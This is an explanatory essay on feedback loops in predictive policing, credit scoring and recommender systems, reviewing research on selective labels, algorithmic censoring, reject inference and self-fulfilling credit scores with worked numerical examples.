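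Some systems predict who will commit crimes instead of where crimes will happen. The Tampa Bay Times found in 2020 that the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, had sent deputies more than 12,500 times to check on people it expected to commit crimes. At least one in ten of the people on the office's list were minors. Such visits could create a recording loop for an individual if the offences deputies discovered raised their score.

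In the UK, outsiders often cannot tell which data a police force's software uses. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, report that as of 2025 only two police forces had published records under the government's transparency standard for algorithms, which is optional for police. They also held a workshop for 30 police officers, community representatives and academics. All three workshop groups that rated hot-spot mapping considered it a medium risk, acceptable only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. All four that rated software for predicting whether individuals will offend said police should not deploy it.

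Jorgensen and colleagues note that police can identify lasting hot spots of violence by combining their own records with hospital and ambulance data. The combined data would also help researchers look for a recording loop, because a hospital treats a stab wound whether or not an officer was nearby when it happened.

Nobody appears to have measured a complete feedback loop in a deployed policing system. Jabri came closest, by showing that PredPol's predictions changed the number of incidents that its algorithm would learn from. The next step would be to run the algorithm again without those changes and see whether it still sent officers to the same squares.

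## What does a lender never learn about the people it refuses?

A lender never learns whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid the loan, because they never received it. Police, by contrast, can learn about crime in places they never patrol, because residents call them.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are visible only for people who received a certain decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) credits the term to a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, whose main example was bail. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail before trial never finds out whether that person would have returned to court or committed a crime if released.

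A lender can lack repayment data for most of its applicants. For *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) assembled 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, a US online lending platform. Repayment outcomes exist for 53,367 of them, about one in seven. Another 180,903 had credit scores below 660, the platform's minimum, and none of these led to a loan, so the data don't show how such borrowers repay.

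More data on the applicants a lender accepts would not show whether those it refuses would have repaid. In an example adapted from Mansouri, a lender knows the outcomes for a quarter of its applicants, and half of those defaulted. On these records, a model that predicts default for everyone and a model that predicts repayment for everyone are each wrong half the time. If all the refused applicants would have repaid, the first model is wrong about 87.5% of all applicants and the second about 12.5%. If they would all have defaulted, the two figures swap, but the lender's records are the same.

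### Why pessimistic errors last

Suppose a lender breaks even when a group repays 90% of its loans, and one group's true repayment rate is 93%. The lender does not know this rate, so it makes 20 trial loans and continues lending if borrowers repay at least 18 of them. There is a 16% chance that they repay 17 or fewer. If that happens, the lender estimates the group's repayment rate at 85% or less and stops lending. It then gets no new repayment data from the group, so it never corrects the estimate.

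The opposite error corrects itself. A group that repays only 87% of its loans has a 51% chance of passing the same trial, but the lender then goes on lending to it, and after 2,000 loans will almost certainly have seen that the rate is below 90%. The lender loses money until it notices, but those losses appear in its accounts, unlike the profits it forgoes by wrongly refusing a group.

The size of the trial makes a great difference to the group that repays 93%.

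| Trial loans | Defaults that make the lender stop | Chance that it wrongly stops |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 or more | 16% |
| 200 | 21 or more | 4% |
| 2,000 | 201 or more | Less than one in a million |

Small groups are therefore more likely to be shut out by chance. A lender that ran 20-loan trials on 100 small groups, all of which truly repaid 93%, would shut out about 16 of them. If it kept reviewing the rest, it would probably shut out more, because a group that passes one review can fail the next. Real credit models reduce this risk by also using data on other borrowers with similar incomes and debts. This protects a small group if its members repay about as often as those borrowers, but it can mislead the lender if they don't.

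In the 20-loan example, the lender's mistake at least stays the same size. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, proved that retraining only on approved applicants can also make a model much worse, even if nobody changes their behaviour. Their example has two types of applicant, a common type that makes up 90% and a rare type that makes up 10%. Everyone repays. The model has a single adjustable number, θ, which cannot be negative, and it predicts these chances of repayment:

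rare type: 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

common type: 1/(1 + e^θ)

The lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 50%. If θ is 0, it approves everyone, but if θ is any higher, it approves only the rare type. Those borrowers all repay, so retraining on their outcomes pushes θ up to the largest value allowed. If that value is 3, the model gives the rare type a 95% chance of repaying and the common type 5%. With outcomes for all applicants, retraining would have brought θ back to 0.

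This model is too simple to predict that both types repay, so good results from one type lower its estimate of the other. A more flexible model would avoid that mistake but would still get no information about the common type.

### Algorithmic censoring

*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) describes people as censored if every successive model refuses them, so that their outcomes never enter the training data. The term comes from statistics, where a censored outcome is one that researchers cannot observe. Censoring is not always a mistake, since the people refused may really be bad risks, but it does harm when the system wrongly presumes a bad outcome and nobody checks.

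The feedback loop can begin in several ways. Old data may leave a group out, as happened when American lenders refused applicants from neighbourhoods near Black districts. Records may also be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, 70% of a group repay, but 40% of those repayments are recorded as defaults, so the group's apparent repayment rate is 42%, below the lender's cut-off of 50%. A lender may also tighten its standards during a downturn and then collect too little data on a group to readmit it later. Or the meaning of an input may change, for instance if applicants no longer have to disclose that they own a home and some owners stop mentioning it.

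Chien and colleagues simulated 12 rounds of lending, each with 100 new applicants and some earlier applicants who reapplied. One group made up 15% of the population, and the researchers deleted all of its successful borrowers from the starting data. In the basic version, the lender approved none of the group's applications, compared with 58.6% when the starting data were complete. With those borrowers deleted, the group's approval rate never exceeded 2.7% in any of eight versions with different links between applicants' features and repayment.

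Ordinary accuracy checks did not reveal the problem. On a standard measure of how well a model separates borrowers who repay from those who default, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the censoring model scored 0.795 on the lender's own records, higher than the 0.779 scored by the model with complete starting data. On a representative sample of applicants, however, the censoring model scored 0.671 and the other 0.777. Retraining could not close this gap without outcomes from people the model would refuse, which the lender could get by approving a few applicants at random.

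The researchers created the censoring by deleting every repayment from one group, so the simulation doesn't measure how often it happens to real lenders. In one common and well-known form, lenders refuse people who have no credit history, and those people cannot build one without a loan. Chien and colleagues estimate that about 26 million Americans are in this position.

### The subprime trap

A group that mainstream banks refuse may still be able to borrow at a higher price. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (Bouyamourn and Tolbert, 2025) models a market with a mainstream bank and a subprime lender, which charges more and can therefore take more risk. The mainstream bank knows that loans to the majority and the minority are equally profitable on average, but it overestimates how widely the minority's repayments vary around their average.

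Variance matters because banks limit their chance of a large loss, a rule known as a value-at-risk constraint. Suppose the mainstream bank expects to earn $2 million a year from lending to the minority, and accepts at most a 5% chance of losing more than $8 million. If returns follow a normal distribution, 5% of them fall more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average. (The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.) The largest standard deviation the bank can accept, in millions of dollars, is therefore

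(expected profit + largest acceptable loss)/1.645 = (2 + 8)/1.645 ≈ 6.1

The true figure is 5, which means a 2.3% chance of an unacceptable loss, so the bank could safely lend. But it believes the figure is 6.5, which would mean a 6.2% chance, so it refuses. The subprime lender charges higher interest, which raises its expected profit to $3 million and its limit to 6.7, so it lends to the minority even if it shares the mainstream bank's mistaken belief.

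In the model, only the lender that makes a loan sees how it turns out. The mainstream bank therefore learns nothing about the minority, keeps its estimate of 6.5 and refuses them again the next year. Bouyamourn and Tolbert prove that these refusals can continue indefinitely. The bank's belief remains false throughout, unlike the pessimistic belief in Coate and Loury's model, which came true because it discouraged effort.

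They also prove that a finite subsidy ends the trap. A regulator pays the bank just enough to bring its risk within the limit. In the example, this payment is 1.645 × 6.5 − 10, or about $0.7 million a year. The bank starts lending to the minority, and its estimate moves towards 5. Once the estimate falls below 6.1, the bank no longer needs the subsidy, and competition forces the subprime lender to drop its premium.

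The proof assumes that the minority is a safe enough risk. If it were not, the bank would keep needing the subsidy. The model also gives the bank's original belief no more weight than a single observation, so a bank that held its belief more firmly would take longer to learn and cost the regulator more.

Bouyamourn and Tolbert cite a 2016 study by Patrick Bayer and colleagues as evidence that something like the trap exists. The study found that African-American and Hispanic borrowers were more concentrated at high-risk lenders, even when their credit records were relatively clean. This fits the model, but the same pattern could arise if those lenders advertised more in minority neighbourhoods.

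### Noisier scores for thinner files

Some groups are harder to assess even when a lender has data on them. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used a panel of credit files for 50 million anonymised American consumers to test how well a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted default in the two years after people applied for a mortgage. They used the same measure as Chien and colleagues of how well a score separates people who default from those who don't. On that measure, the score did 7% worse for minority applicants than for others, and 9% worse for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. Using a separate model of lenders' decisions, Blattner and Nelson estimated that the random error in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as in other applicants'.

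A better algorithm would not solve this. Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on up to 219 variables, and the gap in accuracy hardly changed when they fitted a separate model for each group or gave the groups equal weight. About half of the gap came from what the credit files contained. The score was worse at separating people who would default from those who would not when they had one or two accounts on file (discrimination of 0.72) than when they had 10 to 14 (0.85), and minority consumers were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. The rest of the gap was mostly among people who had never defaulted. Their first default may be harder to predict if their incomes are less steady.

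Blattner and Nelson estimate that making credit scores equally precise across groups would cut the gaps in mortgage approvals by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people it was already inefficient to refuse.

People build their credit files by borrowing, so a refusal today can lead to a noisier score and another refusal later. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis". It would be a recording loop, since it could happen without any change in how reliably people repay. They measured the noise and its likely effect on approvals, but not how much of the noise came from earlier refusals.

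### Guessing the missing outcomes

Lenders have long known that their data are incomplete, and many fill the gaps by guessing whether refused applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, describe several methods. The simplest is to treat every refused applicant as a defaulter. A lender can also use its existing model to predict each refused applicant's risk, and treat only those above a certain risk as defaulters. In a variant called parcelling, it sorts refused applicants into bands by predicted risk and randomly labels a share of each band as defaulters. Other lenders use outside information, such as a credit bureau's score or the applicant's record on another loan.

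Guesses from the lender's own model can repeat its error. Suppose the lender in the 20-loan example saw 17 repayments and then refused 1,000 more applicants from the same group. Its model estimates that 85% would repay, so parcelling adds 850 invented repayments and 150 invented defaults. When the lender retrains the model on all 1,020 records, it again estimates 85%. The estimate is as wrong as before but now appears to rest on 51 times as much evidence. If the lender instead labelled every refused applicant below its 90% break-even point a defaulter, the estimate would fall to 17 in 1,020, or less than 2%.

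Lenders can rarely check their guesses about the people they refuse, because they would have to lend to them. Kreditech, a German company later called Monedo, did this when it approved 1,967 applicants for small loans without using its scoring model. Of these, 66% defaulted, compared with 39% of the borrowers it had approved in the usual way. Its usual screening was therefore keeping out many bad risks, even if it misjudged some individuals.

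*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used these random approvals to test nine ways of correcting for refusals. Only four did better overall than ignoring the refused applicants. The table shows some of the results, and its last column gives the default rate among the applicants each model ranked safest, averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

| Treatment of refused applicants | Discrimination | Default rate among those approved |
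|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label by credit bureau score | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Label by the lender's model, with a cut-off | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| The researchers' own method | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The researchers set aside refused applicants who are very unlike approved borrowers, because a model trained on approved borrowers is least reliable for them. They then use a simpler model to label only the clearest of the remaining cases. The improvement was modest, and they conclude that reject inference has limited potential.

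A lender that approves no applicants at random could easily choose a bad method. In the 2019 study, labelling all refused applicants as defaulters raised the model's discrimination among approved borrowers from 0.730 to 0.733, but lowered it among randomly approved applicants from 0.801 to 0.680. Mansouri found a similar reversal in the LendingClub data. Of three models, the one that gave extra weight to defaults had the smallest errors in the worst 5% of approved loans, but the largest in the worst 5% of all applications. However, the figures for all applications are estimates, and Mansouri had no loans below the 660 minimum to check them against.

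A model can improve even without the outcomes of refused applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues also simulated 500 rounds of lending, in which a model trained only on approved applicants slowly improved as its records grew. It never did as well as a model given everyone's outcomes. Based on its records, the expected default rate among the applicants it ranked safest was only 1.4%, while the true rate was 21%.

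### What other lenders can reveal

People refused by one lender can often borrow from another, and credit bureaus record whether they repay. If five lenders each made 20 separate trial loans to the group that repays 93% of its loans, the chance that all five would stop lending to it is about one in 9,000. Any lender that continued would learn that the group is profitable, and the others could see the repayments in credit files.

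Blattner and Nelson used such files to check whether refused mortgage applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans. They could check this for nearly all of the applicants. Shared files would also weaken the subprime trap, because the mainstream bank could see minority borrowers repaying the subprime lender.

But lenders that buy the same score, or train their models on the same bureau's data, are likely to make the same mistakes. The one-in-9,000 figure would then be far too low. Credit files also hold the least information about people who have borrowed the least, and some lenders, such as payday lenders, do not report to the main bureaus. The missing payday loans may not matter much, since adding them to Blattner and Nelson's models did not narrow the gap in accuracy between groups.

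In the random-approval test, labelling refused applicants by their bureau scores gave slightly worse results than ignoring them. This is only weak evidence against shared files, because a score is a cruder guide than someone's actual record on other loans, and the test covered only one lender.

Another lender's records also show only how people repaid on that lender's terms. If high interest makes default more likely, a group that can borrow only from subprime lenders will default more often than it would have on a mainstream bank's cheaper loans. The bank may see those defaults in the shared files and conclude it was right to refuse the group.

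## Does a low credit score cause default?

People with low credit scores default more often than people with high ones, which is what we would expect if the scores are accurate. The same pattern would appear if low scores caused defaults by making credit more expensive or harder to get. To separate the two explanations, researchers need something that changes a person's score but not their finances. They have found several natural experiments of this kind, which come closer to measuring a behaviour loop than any evidence from policing does.

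### Two weeks and a day

When someone applies for a loan, the lender usually checks their credit file, which leaves a record called an inquiry. A string of inquiries can lower a person's score, because people who keep applying for credit may be in financial trouble. But anyone comparing car loans also collects several inquiries, so scoring formulas often count those made close together as one. *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, 2026) used a formula with a 14-day window.

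Suppose two people each apply to two lenders. One makes the second application just inside the 14-day window and the other makes it a day later. Both files contain two inquiries, but the formula counts one for the first person and two for the second. A lender who looked only at the scores would therefore prefer the first person, even though the files are almost identical. If people just outside the window go on to default more often, the score is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It compares people on either side of a cut-off where the treatment, in this case the score, jumps and nothing else should.

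The comparison would mislead if applicants who knew about the rule hurried to meet it, since they might also manage their debts better. But few people are likely to know exactly which window applies to them. Scoring companies use different windows, and FICO's *A Better Way to Treat Inquiries* describes a 45-day one for student, car and mortgage loans.

Duarte and Fonseca found that counting an extra inquiry lowered credit scores by five points on average. The default rate rose by 3.2 percentage points over two years among people with earlier derogatory marks, such as seriously overdue debts, but did not change among people with clean records.

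That is a large effect for five points on a scale that usually runs from 300 to 850. One possible reason is that lenders use cut-offs. If a lender refuses everyone below 600, a five-point fall disqualifies an applicant at 602 but may not affect one at 702. People with derogatory marks are more likely to be near a cut-off, and they probably have fewer alternatives if they are refused. Everyone in the comparison had also just applied for credit, so a lender was about to use their score. Five points may matter much less to people who aren't looking for a loan.

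### How much of the link is self-fulfilling?

Duarte and Fonseca estimate that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling for people with derogatory marks. A share of this kind compares two slopes:

self-fulfilling share = (change in default that a one-point change in score causes) / (difference in default between people whose scores are one point apart)

The lower slope measures how well the score predicts default, for whatever reason. The upper slope measures how much the same person's chance of default would change with a different score. Suppose people who score 500 default 20 percentage points more often than people who score 600. If the upper slope is 13% of the lower one, the scores themselves cause 2.6 of those points, and the other 17.4 would remain if lenders never saw the scores.

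The 3.2-point rise cannot hold across the whole range of scores. At 3.2 percentage points per five-point drop, a 100-point drop would add 64 percentage points, more than three times the gap in this example. The 13% is therefore best read as a cautious minimum, and the larger figure applies to people near the 14-day cut-off.

In Hardt's recursion, the average outcome is s + b × prediction. Once retraining has settled, the prediction equals the outcome, so the prediction causes a fraction b of the outcome. A self-fulfilling share of 13% therefore corresponds to a feedback strength of 0.13. Such a loop would enlarge underlying differences in risk by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.13), or about 1.15. This feedback is far weaker than the invented borrowers' 0.5 or 0.8, and retraining would settle quickly. The estimate of 0.13 is only a minimum, and it rests on the assumption that all borrowers with derogatory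 marks respond equally.

Duarte and Fonseca show that a credit-scoring company would want to limit the defaults its scores cause if it aims to make accurate forecasts, but not if it aims to separate defaulters from everyone else.

Suppose half of a lender's borrowers have low scores and half have high scores. If scores had no effect, 20% of the low scorers and 5% of the high scorers would default. Now suppose that having a low score raises the first rate to 30%, and the forecasts are updated to match. The mean squared error rises from 0.104 to 0.129, because an outcome with a 30% chance is harder to forecast than one with a 20% chance. But discrimination between defaulters and other borrowers improves from 0.67 to 0.72, because the extra defaulters all had low scores and so count as successes.

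Credit modellers rely heavily on discrimination, which is how well a score separates borrowers who default from those who repay. The lending studies by Blattner and Nelson and by Kozodoi and colleagues also used it as their main measure. A scoring company that competes on this measure has no reason to look for the defaults it causes, and could lose customers by preventing them, because its scores might then separate borrowers less well.

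### A larger estimate from online borrowers

Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Alexander Wirth of the University of Michigan found a much larger effect among borrowers on an online lending marketplace. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate*, they used a regulatory change in March 2020 that gave borrowers of similar risk different credit ratings. A FICO score one standard deviation higher reduced the default rate over the following year by 76%.

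Some of the contrast with Duarte and Fonseca comes from the units. A standard deviation covers many more than five points, and the 76% is a proportion of the default rate, while the 3.2 is in percentage points. Suppose a standard deviation is 50 points and each point has the same proportional effect. A five-point drop would then raise the default rate by about 15%, or three percentage points for someone with a 20% chance of default. That is close to Duarte and Fonseca's result for people with derogatory marks. If a standard deviation is 100 points, the increase is only 1.5 percentage points.

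The two studies' findings still differ on how widely the effect extends. Duarte and Fonseca found no effect among people with clean records. If Purnanandam and Wirth's estimate applied to borrowers generally, a score one standard deviation lower would by itself make a person four times as likely to default as someone with the same underlying risk. The score would then predict little apart from its own effects.

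Online borrowers may be unusually sensitive to their scores, because many use these loans to pay off credit cards and need another lender's approval to do it. Timing may matter too, because the rule changed in the month that pandemic lockdowns began, when a household that had lost its income might have needed credit to keep up its payments. If lockdowns did less harm to the borrowers whose scores were raised than to the others, the estimate would also include that difference. Duarte and Fonseca's estimate is safer for ordinary times because the 14-day cut-off does not depend on one unusual month, though it concerns a smaller change in scores.

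Credit files often contain errors. Purnanandam and Wirth conclude that an error that lowers a score can harm a borrower long after the bureau has corrected it, because any default it caused stays on the file. This holds even if the true effect of a low score on default is much smaller than they estimate.

### Bad luck with the exchange rate

Garmaise and Natividad (2017), in *Consumer Default, Credit Reporting, and Borrowing Constraints*, followed borrowers for longer, using a banking regulation in Peru. Banks there rate each customer from 0 (normal) to 4 (loss) by how late their payments are, and enter the ratings in a public register. If a bank holding at least 20% of someone's debt gives them a bad rating, their other lenders must adopt it.

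Many Peruvians borrowed in both soles and US dollars. A borrower might have 19% of their debt in a badly overdue dollar loan at one bank and 81% in a healthy soles loan at another. If the dollar strengthens, the overdue loan passes 20% of the total, and the second bank has to downgrade the borrower even though their behaviour hasn't changed. If the currencies were reversed, the overdue loan would stay below 20%. Garmaise and Natividad used data on 54,961 people from 2001 to 2011 to compare borrowers whom the exchange rate had pushed just above 20% with those just below. The two groups had similar debts, ratings and credit histories beforehand.

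The table shows how the borrowers above the line differed from those below it.

| Outcome | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total borrowing, for those still with a bank | No clear change | −32% | −37% |
| Unused credit | No clear change | −19% | −23% |
| Left the consumer loan market | No clear change | +2.1 points | +3.7 points |
| Had a loan in court collection | No clear change | No clear change | +2.7 points |
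| Paid off a loan already in court collection | +12.4 points | +17.1 points | +20.1 points |
| Already had one loan in court collection, and another followed | +5.5 points | +8.9 points | +10.0 points |

Court collection follows severe delinquency, so the fourth row is the closest measure of default. On average 13% of the sample had a loan in court collection, and the downgrade raised this share by about a fifth. The last two rows cover only people who already had a loan in collection when the exchange rate moved. They became more likely to pay off their worst debt, but also more likely to fall badly behind on another. Garmaise and Natividad attribute the repayments to a wake-up call. The new delinquencies began in the first year, before total borrowing fell, so lost credit cannot easily explain all of them. Some borrowers may have moved money from one debt to the other.

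The banks had enough information to see that the exchange rate had caused the downgrade, but they may not have thought it worth checking. The effect on ratings faded within about a year, yet borrowing fell only in the second and third years, which suggests that lenders kept reacting to the old entry in the register. But Garmaise and Natividad could not see loan applications, so they cannot tell whether banks refused these borrowers or the borrowers expected a refusal and didn't apply.

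The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. In the main analysis, being above the line according to the exchange rate raised the chance of actually being above it by only about 13 percentage points, because borrowers' balances also changed for other reasons. If the whole effect came from people who actually crossed, the 2.7-point rise in court collection would mean a rise of about 21 points among them, a large effect for a temporary downgrade. The court collection estimate is also statistically significant only at the 10% level, narrowly missing the 5% level.

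Garmaise and Natividad also studied borrowers who received the worst rating from every bank. These borrowers borrow far less afterwards, partly because of whatever ruined their finances and partly because of the rating. The researchers attribute between 25% and 65% of the fall to the rating alone, depending on how many years they look ahead. This range measures lost borrowing, not default, so it doesn't indicate whether Duarte and Fonseca's 13% is too low.

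### A stigma without extra defaults

A lower score can also restrict someone's credit without making them default. *High-cost debt and perceived creditworthiness* (Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania, 2021) found that taking a high-cost loan in the UK reduced people's credit scores and their later borrowing from banks, but did not affect how well they repaid their debts.

Their earlier draft, *High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation* (2017), describes the lender as a chain of shops making small loans, typically £200 for six months, at an average annual interest rate above 700%. Each shop assigned new applicants to loan officers at random, except that it matched some by language. Some officers approved more applicants than others, so two similar people could get different decisions depending on which officer was free. This let the researchers compare applicants whose chances of getting a loan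 differed for reasons unrelated to their finances.

In the draft, the loan lowered the average borrower's score by 4.7% in the same quarter and by 10% after a year. Taking the loan was enough to cause the immediate fall, without any missed payments, because borrowers were doing no worse on their debts at that point, and possibly better. Over the following year they applied for more credit from ordinary lenders but did not receive more. For applicants whose scores were already close to the lender's minimum, the loan made no difference to the score or to later borrowing from banks, presumably because other lenders learned nothing new from it.

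The 2017 draft also reported more default a year later among average borrowers, measured partly by court judgments, and called the process self-fulfilling. The published version dropped that finding and instead describes a "self-reinforcing stigma", which makes the case less like a behaviour loop and more like a recording loop. If banks turn these borrowers away and they go back to high-cost lenders, their files will contain more of the loans that lower scores, even though they repay as before. The score would then be too pessimistic, and a lender could discover this by checking how they repaid. The same check would find no error in a self-fulfilling score, because the borrowers would default as predicted.

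### From a lower score to a missed payment

A low credit score can make borrowing more expensive. On a $15,000 car loan over five years, the monthly payment is $304 at 8% interest and $349 at 14%. Someone who can spare $330 a month can afford the first loan but not the second. Liberman and colleagues' draft cites a 2009 study by Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, which found that high interest rates worsen repayment, partly because borrowers have less to gain from keeping up payments on an expensive loan. But a lower score doesn't raise the interest rate on a borrower's existing fixed-rate loans, so this effect comes mainly through new loans and may take time.

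The effect of being refused credit depends on who refuses and what the applicant does next. A household may miss payments on an expensive debt if a bank won't refinance it, but it may be better off if it can't get another expensive loan. In Peru, downgraded borrowers started fewer relationships with new banks and were 2.5 percentage points less likely to register for business tax within two years. If some of them gave up plans to start a business because they couldn't get credit, they lost future income as well as a loan.

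Unused credit is also a reserve for emergencies. A person with $2,000 available on a card can pay for a car repair and keep driving to work, but if the bank has cut their limit, they may have to skip a loan payment. The fall in unused credit in Peru fits this explanation. So does the timing, since severe delinquency in the sample as a whole rose only after credit had shrunk. Kevin Johnson faced the same risk when American Express cut his limit. None of these results shows how much each channel contributes.

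The loop closes because the extra defaults go on the borrower's credit file and lower the score again. *Life after (Soft) Default* (2023) tracked American consumers who fell 90 days behind on a debt without going bankrupt or losing a home. Their scores dropped by about 100 points compared with those of similar people, and were still about 40 points lower five years later. Combining this with Duarte and Fonseca's result gives a rough estimate of the further fall in scores. If an extra inquiry causes 3.2 more people in every 100 to default, and each loses 100 points, the average score falls by another three points or so, though people with damaged files may lose less than 100 points from another default. About three of the 100 people bear all of this further loss, and the other 97 lose only the original five points.

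Removing negative entries from a credit file doesn't always help the borrower. In April 2023, American credit bureaus stopped reporting medical debts below $500 that had gone to collectors. Duarte, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Deleting Medical Debt from Consumer Credit Reports*, compared people with debts just below and just above that amount. The change cut reported medical collections by 61%, but the researchers found no sign that anyone benefited over the next two years. They also built scoring models and found that medical debts of any size added very little information. Removing the debts therefore gave lenders little reason to treat people differently.

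### When the loan does the damage

If low scores cause default by restricting credit, it might seem that lenders should approve more people. But a borrower who cannot repay ends up with a lower score than if the lender had refused. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) examined this risk in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. In their model, a refused applicant's score stays the same, while an approved applicant's score rises after repayment and falls after default. In simulations they set the rise at 75 points and the fall at 150. For someone who repays with probability p, the expected change is

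75p − 150(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above two-thirds. Suppose that a default costs the lender four times what it earns from a repaid loan. It then makes money only on applicants with p above 80%. Those between 67% and 80% would gain from a loan, on average, but the lender refuses them. Those below 67% would lose.

A rule that requires equal approval rates can make a lender approve so many risky applicants that a group's average credit score falls. For example, a group of 100 applicants might include 20 with an 85% chance of repaying, 20 with a 70% chance and 60 with a 55% chance. If the lender approves only the safest 20, the group's average score rises by about eight points. If it approves the safest 40, the average rises by almost ten. But if it has to approve 90 to match its approval rate for a safer group, the average falls by more than three. Liu and colleagues proved that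 the rule can harm a disadvantaged group in this way. They also proved that, without the rule, a profit-maximising lender will not lower the group's average if the lender's loss from a default, relative to its gain from a repayment, is larger than the drop in a borrower's score after a default, relative to the rise after a repayment.

Whether a loan raises a borrower's score on average depends heavily on the assumed changes in score. If default lowers the score by 100 points, as *Life after (Soft) Default* found in the short run, and repayment raises it by 75, a loan helps on average when the probability of repayment, p, is above 57%. If repayment adds only 25 points, p has to be above 80%. The model covers a single round of lending and assumes that refusal does no harm, which Duarte and Fonseca's results call into question. A regulator would have to weigh the defaults caused by refusals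 and low scores against those caused by loans.

Defaults of the second kind do happen. Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt (2019), in *How do payday loans affect borrowers?*, linked 99% of the payday loans approved in the UK over two years to credit files. The loans gave borrowers cash for a short time, followed by persistent increases in default and in unauthorised overdrafts. Liberman and colleagues found no effect on repayment, but they studied a single lender, whose customers may not have been typical.

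A higher score can also cause trouble. Chava, Paradkar and Zhang studied Americans who borrowed through online marketplaces, often to pay off credit cards. Their card balances fell at first, their scores rose by 14 or 21 points, depending on the set of estimates, and card companies raised their limits. Within a year their card balances had returned to the old level, and they also had the online loan. Over two years they were 65% or 96% more likely to default. The improved score was a self-defeating prediction, since it helped to bring about the debt that made it wrong. People who turn to online lenders may already be heading for difficulty, which would exaggerate the effect. Still, Purnanandam and Wirth found the opposite sequence, and the contrast suggests that the feedback from scores can be positive for people who need credit to keep up with their bills and negative for people who borrow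 too much when credit is available.

### Individuals and groups

All of these measurements concern individuals whose own scores or loans changed. Liu and colleagues' result is about groups, but it comes from a model. The difference between individuals and groups matters because a credit score is based on a person's own file, unlike the group proxy in Johnson's case. If one resident of a street defaults, the default is recorded in that person's file and does not change the neighbours' scores. It can affect the neighbours only if a lender uses the street as an input, or if a scoring company later refits its formula and gives more weight to a trait the residents share.

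Default rates could still diverge between groups without any such link. Suppose 40% of people in one group and 20% in another have derogatory marks, and everyone's score falls by five points. If Duarte and Fonseca's estimates applied to both groups, default would rise by about 1.3 percentage points in the first and 0.6 in the second. The group that started with more derogatory marks would then gain more of them, even though the formula treats everyone alike. This calculation assumes that all members respond like people who have just applied for credit, and nobody has yet measured a gap widening in this way between real groups.

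## Do recommender systems create the tastes they predict?

Unlike a credit score, a recommender system relies heavily on what similar users did, because it has to predict how a person will react to things they have never seen. It also controls much of what that person gets to choose from next.

The simplest method predicts what a user will like from the ratings of similar users, called neighbours. Suppose Maya has rated 40 films on a streaming site. The system finds the 50 users whose ratings are most like hers, and if 30 of them liked a thriller that she hasn't seen, it might give the thriller a score of 0.6. A documentary that none of the 50 has watched gets no score, so the system has no basis for recommending it.

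Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, describe a more common method called matrix factorisation. It represents each user and each item by a short list of numbers. To predict how much a user will like an item, the system multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. If Maya's numbers are (0.9, 0.2) and the thriller's are (0.8, 0.1), the score is

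0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A romance with the numbers (0.1, 0.9) would score only 0.27. The algorithm adjusts the numbers until the scores fit the record of who chose what, and nobody decides what the numbers stand for. Users with similar histories therefore get similar numbers. If Maya had rated only one film, her numbers would depend almost entirely on what else people who chose that film had chosen.

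The site then shows Maya the films with the highest scores, she picks one, and the site retrains its model using her choice as new evidence of her taste. Her history now looks more like her neighbours', so their choices influence her next list even more. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) warns that even small distortions compound as this cycle repeats.

### Clicks, tastes and supply

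What people click on depends partly on what a platform shows them, which can create a recording loop. If two cookery videos are equally appealing but the platform shows one nine times as often, that video will get about nine times as many clicks, and a model that only counts clicks will continue to favour it.

Dividing clicks by displays would correct this, as dividing by police visits did for crime records, but an item's place in the list also matters. Chaney and colleagues' simulated users give an item in nth place a weight of n^(−0.8), which roughly matches how click rates fall on real lists. An item in tenth place must appeal to a user more than six times as much as the item in first place to have the same chance of being chosen.

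The same problem affects data from real platforms. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that posts in X's algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 for posts in the chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows. The algorithm probably favours posts that already have many likes, but it also increases their likes by showing them to more people, and the totals do not separate these two effects.

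Recommendations can also change what people like. Someone who keeps seeing cookery videos may become a keen cook and start looking for them, which is a behaviour loop. A second behaviour loop involves the people who make the videos. If cookery videos get more views, creators may make more of them, and even users who ignore recommendations will then find more cookery on the platform.

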